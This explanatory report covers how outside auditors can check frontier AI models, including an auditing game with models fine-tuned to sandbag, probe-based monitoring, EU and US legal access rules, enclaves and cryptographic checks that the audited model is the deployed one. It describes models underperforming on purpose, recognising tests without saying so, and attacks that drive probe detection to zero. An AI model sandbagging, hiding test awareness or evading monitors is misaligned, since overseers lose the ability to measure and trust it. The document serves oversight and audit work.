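The evidence on whether internal access helps auditors is less favourable than they might hope. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this with a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the others were honest. A blue team tried to tell them apart.

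The blue team couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models, even though it could use their text, their internals or further training. Methods based on text failed because the red team had taught the models to imitate a weaker model convincingly, so their wrong answers contained no obvious sign of deceit. Methods based on internals gave some useful signals, but not enough to identify sandbagging dependably.

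Training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models showed their full performance, but some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The Institute recommends that developers train a model on examples that closely match the test before they measure what it can do.

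Permission to fine-tune a model may therefore be more useful to auditors than permission to inspect its internals, at least when they want to measure a dangerous ability. If training reveals the ability, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding it. A developer could offer this without handing over the weights. The auditor would supply the demonstrations and the test, and the developer would train a temporary copy of the model and return its answers. Training on one demonstration takes very little computation, but it needs much more memory than ordinary use.

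OpenAI used a different arrangement to test how dangerous a malicious user could make its open model gpt-oss by fine-tuning it. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run them. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. The reviewers could judge whether the experiments were sensible, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run them as described.

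Five models are too few to estimate how often any of these methods would succeed, and models fine-tuned to sandbag may differ from one that learned to underperform by itself. Still, the game is a reason not to treat white-box access as a guarantee. Under the definition of monitorability in the Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026), activations help only if somebody can draw correct conclusions from them.

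Apollo Research argues for deeper access because capable models can recognise tests and are likely to get better at hiding it. Under current voluntary arrangements, evaluators check for this mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, when developers let them. Anthropic's NLA results suggest that reading the reasoning isn't always enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of recognising tests without writing anything about it.

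### What the law requires

European rules come closest to asking for access to activations. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) says developers should give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, "model activations, gradients, logits" and other raw outputs. "As appropriate" leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and the Code says developers should also consider the security risks of giving this access. For models already on the market, it says independent evaluators should get free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safety training, but that passage doesn't mention activations.

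The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Article 92 of the Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". This gives the Commission, but not auditors in general, a plausible legal route to a model's internals.

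American state laws say much less about access:

| Law | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties | Every year from 2028 |

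The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the dates and duties for New York and California. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by stating that it involved none. SB 53 does not mention activations or gradients.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Requiring an audit doesn't settle what the auditor may read. An auditor could use documents and interviews to check whether a company runs the monitors it has promised, without seeing any probe scores. This wouldn't show whether the monitors work, but it would be useful, since Anthropic's biological classifiers were missing from contractors' conversations for almost a year.

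### Bringing the probe to the model

An auditor who wants results rather than raw activations can send the tool to the developer. A linear probe for one layer of Kimi K2 is a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 kilobytes. The developer runs the probe on texts the auditor chooses and returns one score per text. If the auditor has no activations to train on, the developer can train the probe on the auditor's labelled examples, and the auditor can hold back other examples to test it.

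Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so a single score reveals very little about the activation. But an auditor who ran 7,168 linearly independent probes on the same activation could solve for every number in it. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of probes per text, rounding the scores, or returning only whether each score passed a threshold.

The drawback for the auditor is that the developer now has the probe. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers with access to a probe, or control over the model's training, reduced the share of cases the probe caught to zero. A developer could also do this unintentionally, if its engineers used the auditor's probe to choose between versions of a model and ended up with one that the probe misreads. An auditor should therefore keep some probes secret until the day of the test and replace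 them afterwards.

For work that goes beyond probes, researchers already use remote interfaces on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes the best-known one, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service that keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes code that marks which activations to save or change. The software turns this code into a list of operations and sends it to the server, which carries them out during the forward pass and returns only the requested values. Many researchers can share one copy of the model, so none has to rent GPUs to host it.

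A developer could build the same thing for a closed model. For activation patching, the auditor would send two prompts, a layer and a position, and get back one number, the change in the logit difference between two answers. The 6,100 patched runs in the earlier example about test awareness would return 6,100 numbers instead of gigabytes of activations. The developer would have to restrict the permitted operations, because an auditor who could run any code could copy out the weights. These restrictions would rule out some new methods, so an auditor who wanted to try one might still need to work on site.

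A secure enclave could let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's files. An enclave is part of a chip that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's owner can't normally read it. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software it has loaded. The developer would load its model, the auditor would load its probe, and only the agreed scores would come out. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical language model queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer inputs. An overhead near 7% is several times what a cascade with a probe adds, but it hardly matters for an audit of a fixed set of prompts.

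Enclaves are less secure against someone who can physically open the machine. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, and that an attacker could use the keys to forge attestations. In an audit, the developer or its cloud provider usually has the machine. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to move its weights there, which it may consider riskier than letting auditors in.

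### Who checks that it was the right model

An attestation, a probe score or a week at the developer's office is of little use if the audited model isn't the one customers use. The two can differ without any fraud, because developers update models, compress them to save money and route requests between versions. Even a small update can change a probe's false alarm rate.

An auditor can detect some model substitutions from text alone. The auditor collects many answers to a set of prompts during the audit, collects more answers to the same prompts from the public service later, and tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for open Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* and found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. The test requires no cooperation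 from the service, and the auditor pays only for the answers. It can miss a model that differs only on rare prompts, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

For stronger checks, the developer commits to a set of weights before the audit by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. The developer then has to show that a particular answer came from weights with that fingerprint.

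One way to check that an answer came from the model a developer committed to is to keep a small record of the activations behind it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses selected values from the model's last activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes for a 200,000-token session. A checker later runs the text through the committed model and compares the activations with the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The checker needs to run the weights, however, so for a closed model it would have to be someone on the developer's premises or software inside an enclave.

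A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving 1,000 randomly chosen runs would take about 250 hours on one machine, which is feasible for an audit, but proving a million would take 250,000 hours. Proofs for a frontier model would take longer. They would also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which might not exactly match the served version.

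In principle, the same proof could cover a probe. The activation is already one of the values in the computation, so the developer would only have to prove one more weighted sum. The auditor would then know that the score came from the committed model. No frontier developer is known to offer this, so auditors still rely mostly on the developer's word, supported by spot checks like METR's tracing of 100 messages.

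Redwood Research wants outsiders to confirm how much reasoning each company's models can do without writing it down. It argues that auditors could do this without cryptography or access to the models' designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the auditors. The same approach could settle whether the audited model is the deployed one, since the engineers who release a model know which version they released. It takes a few hours of interviews and works as long as at least one of the people who know is willing to speak up.
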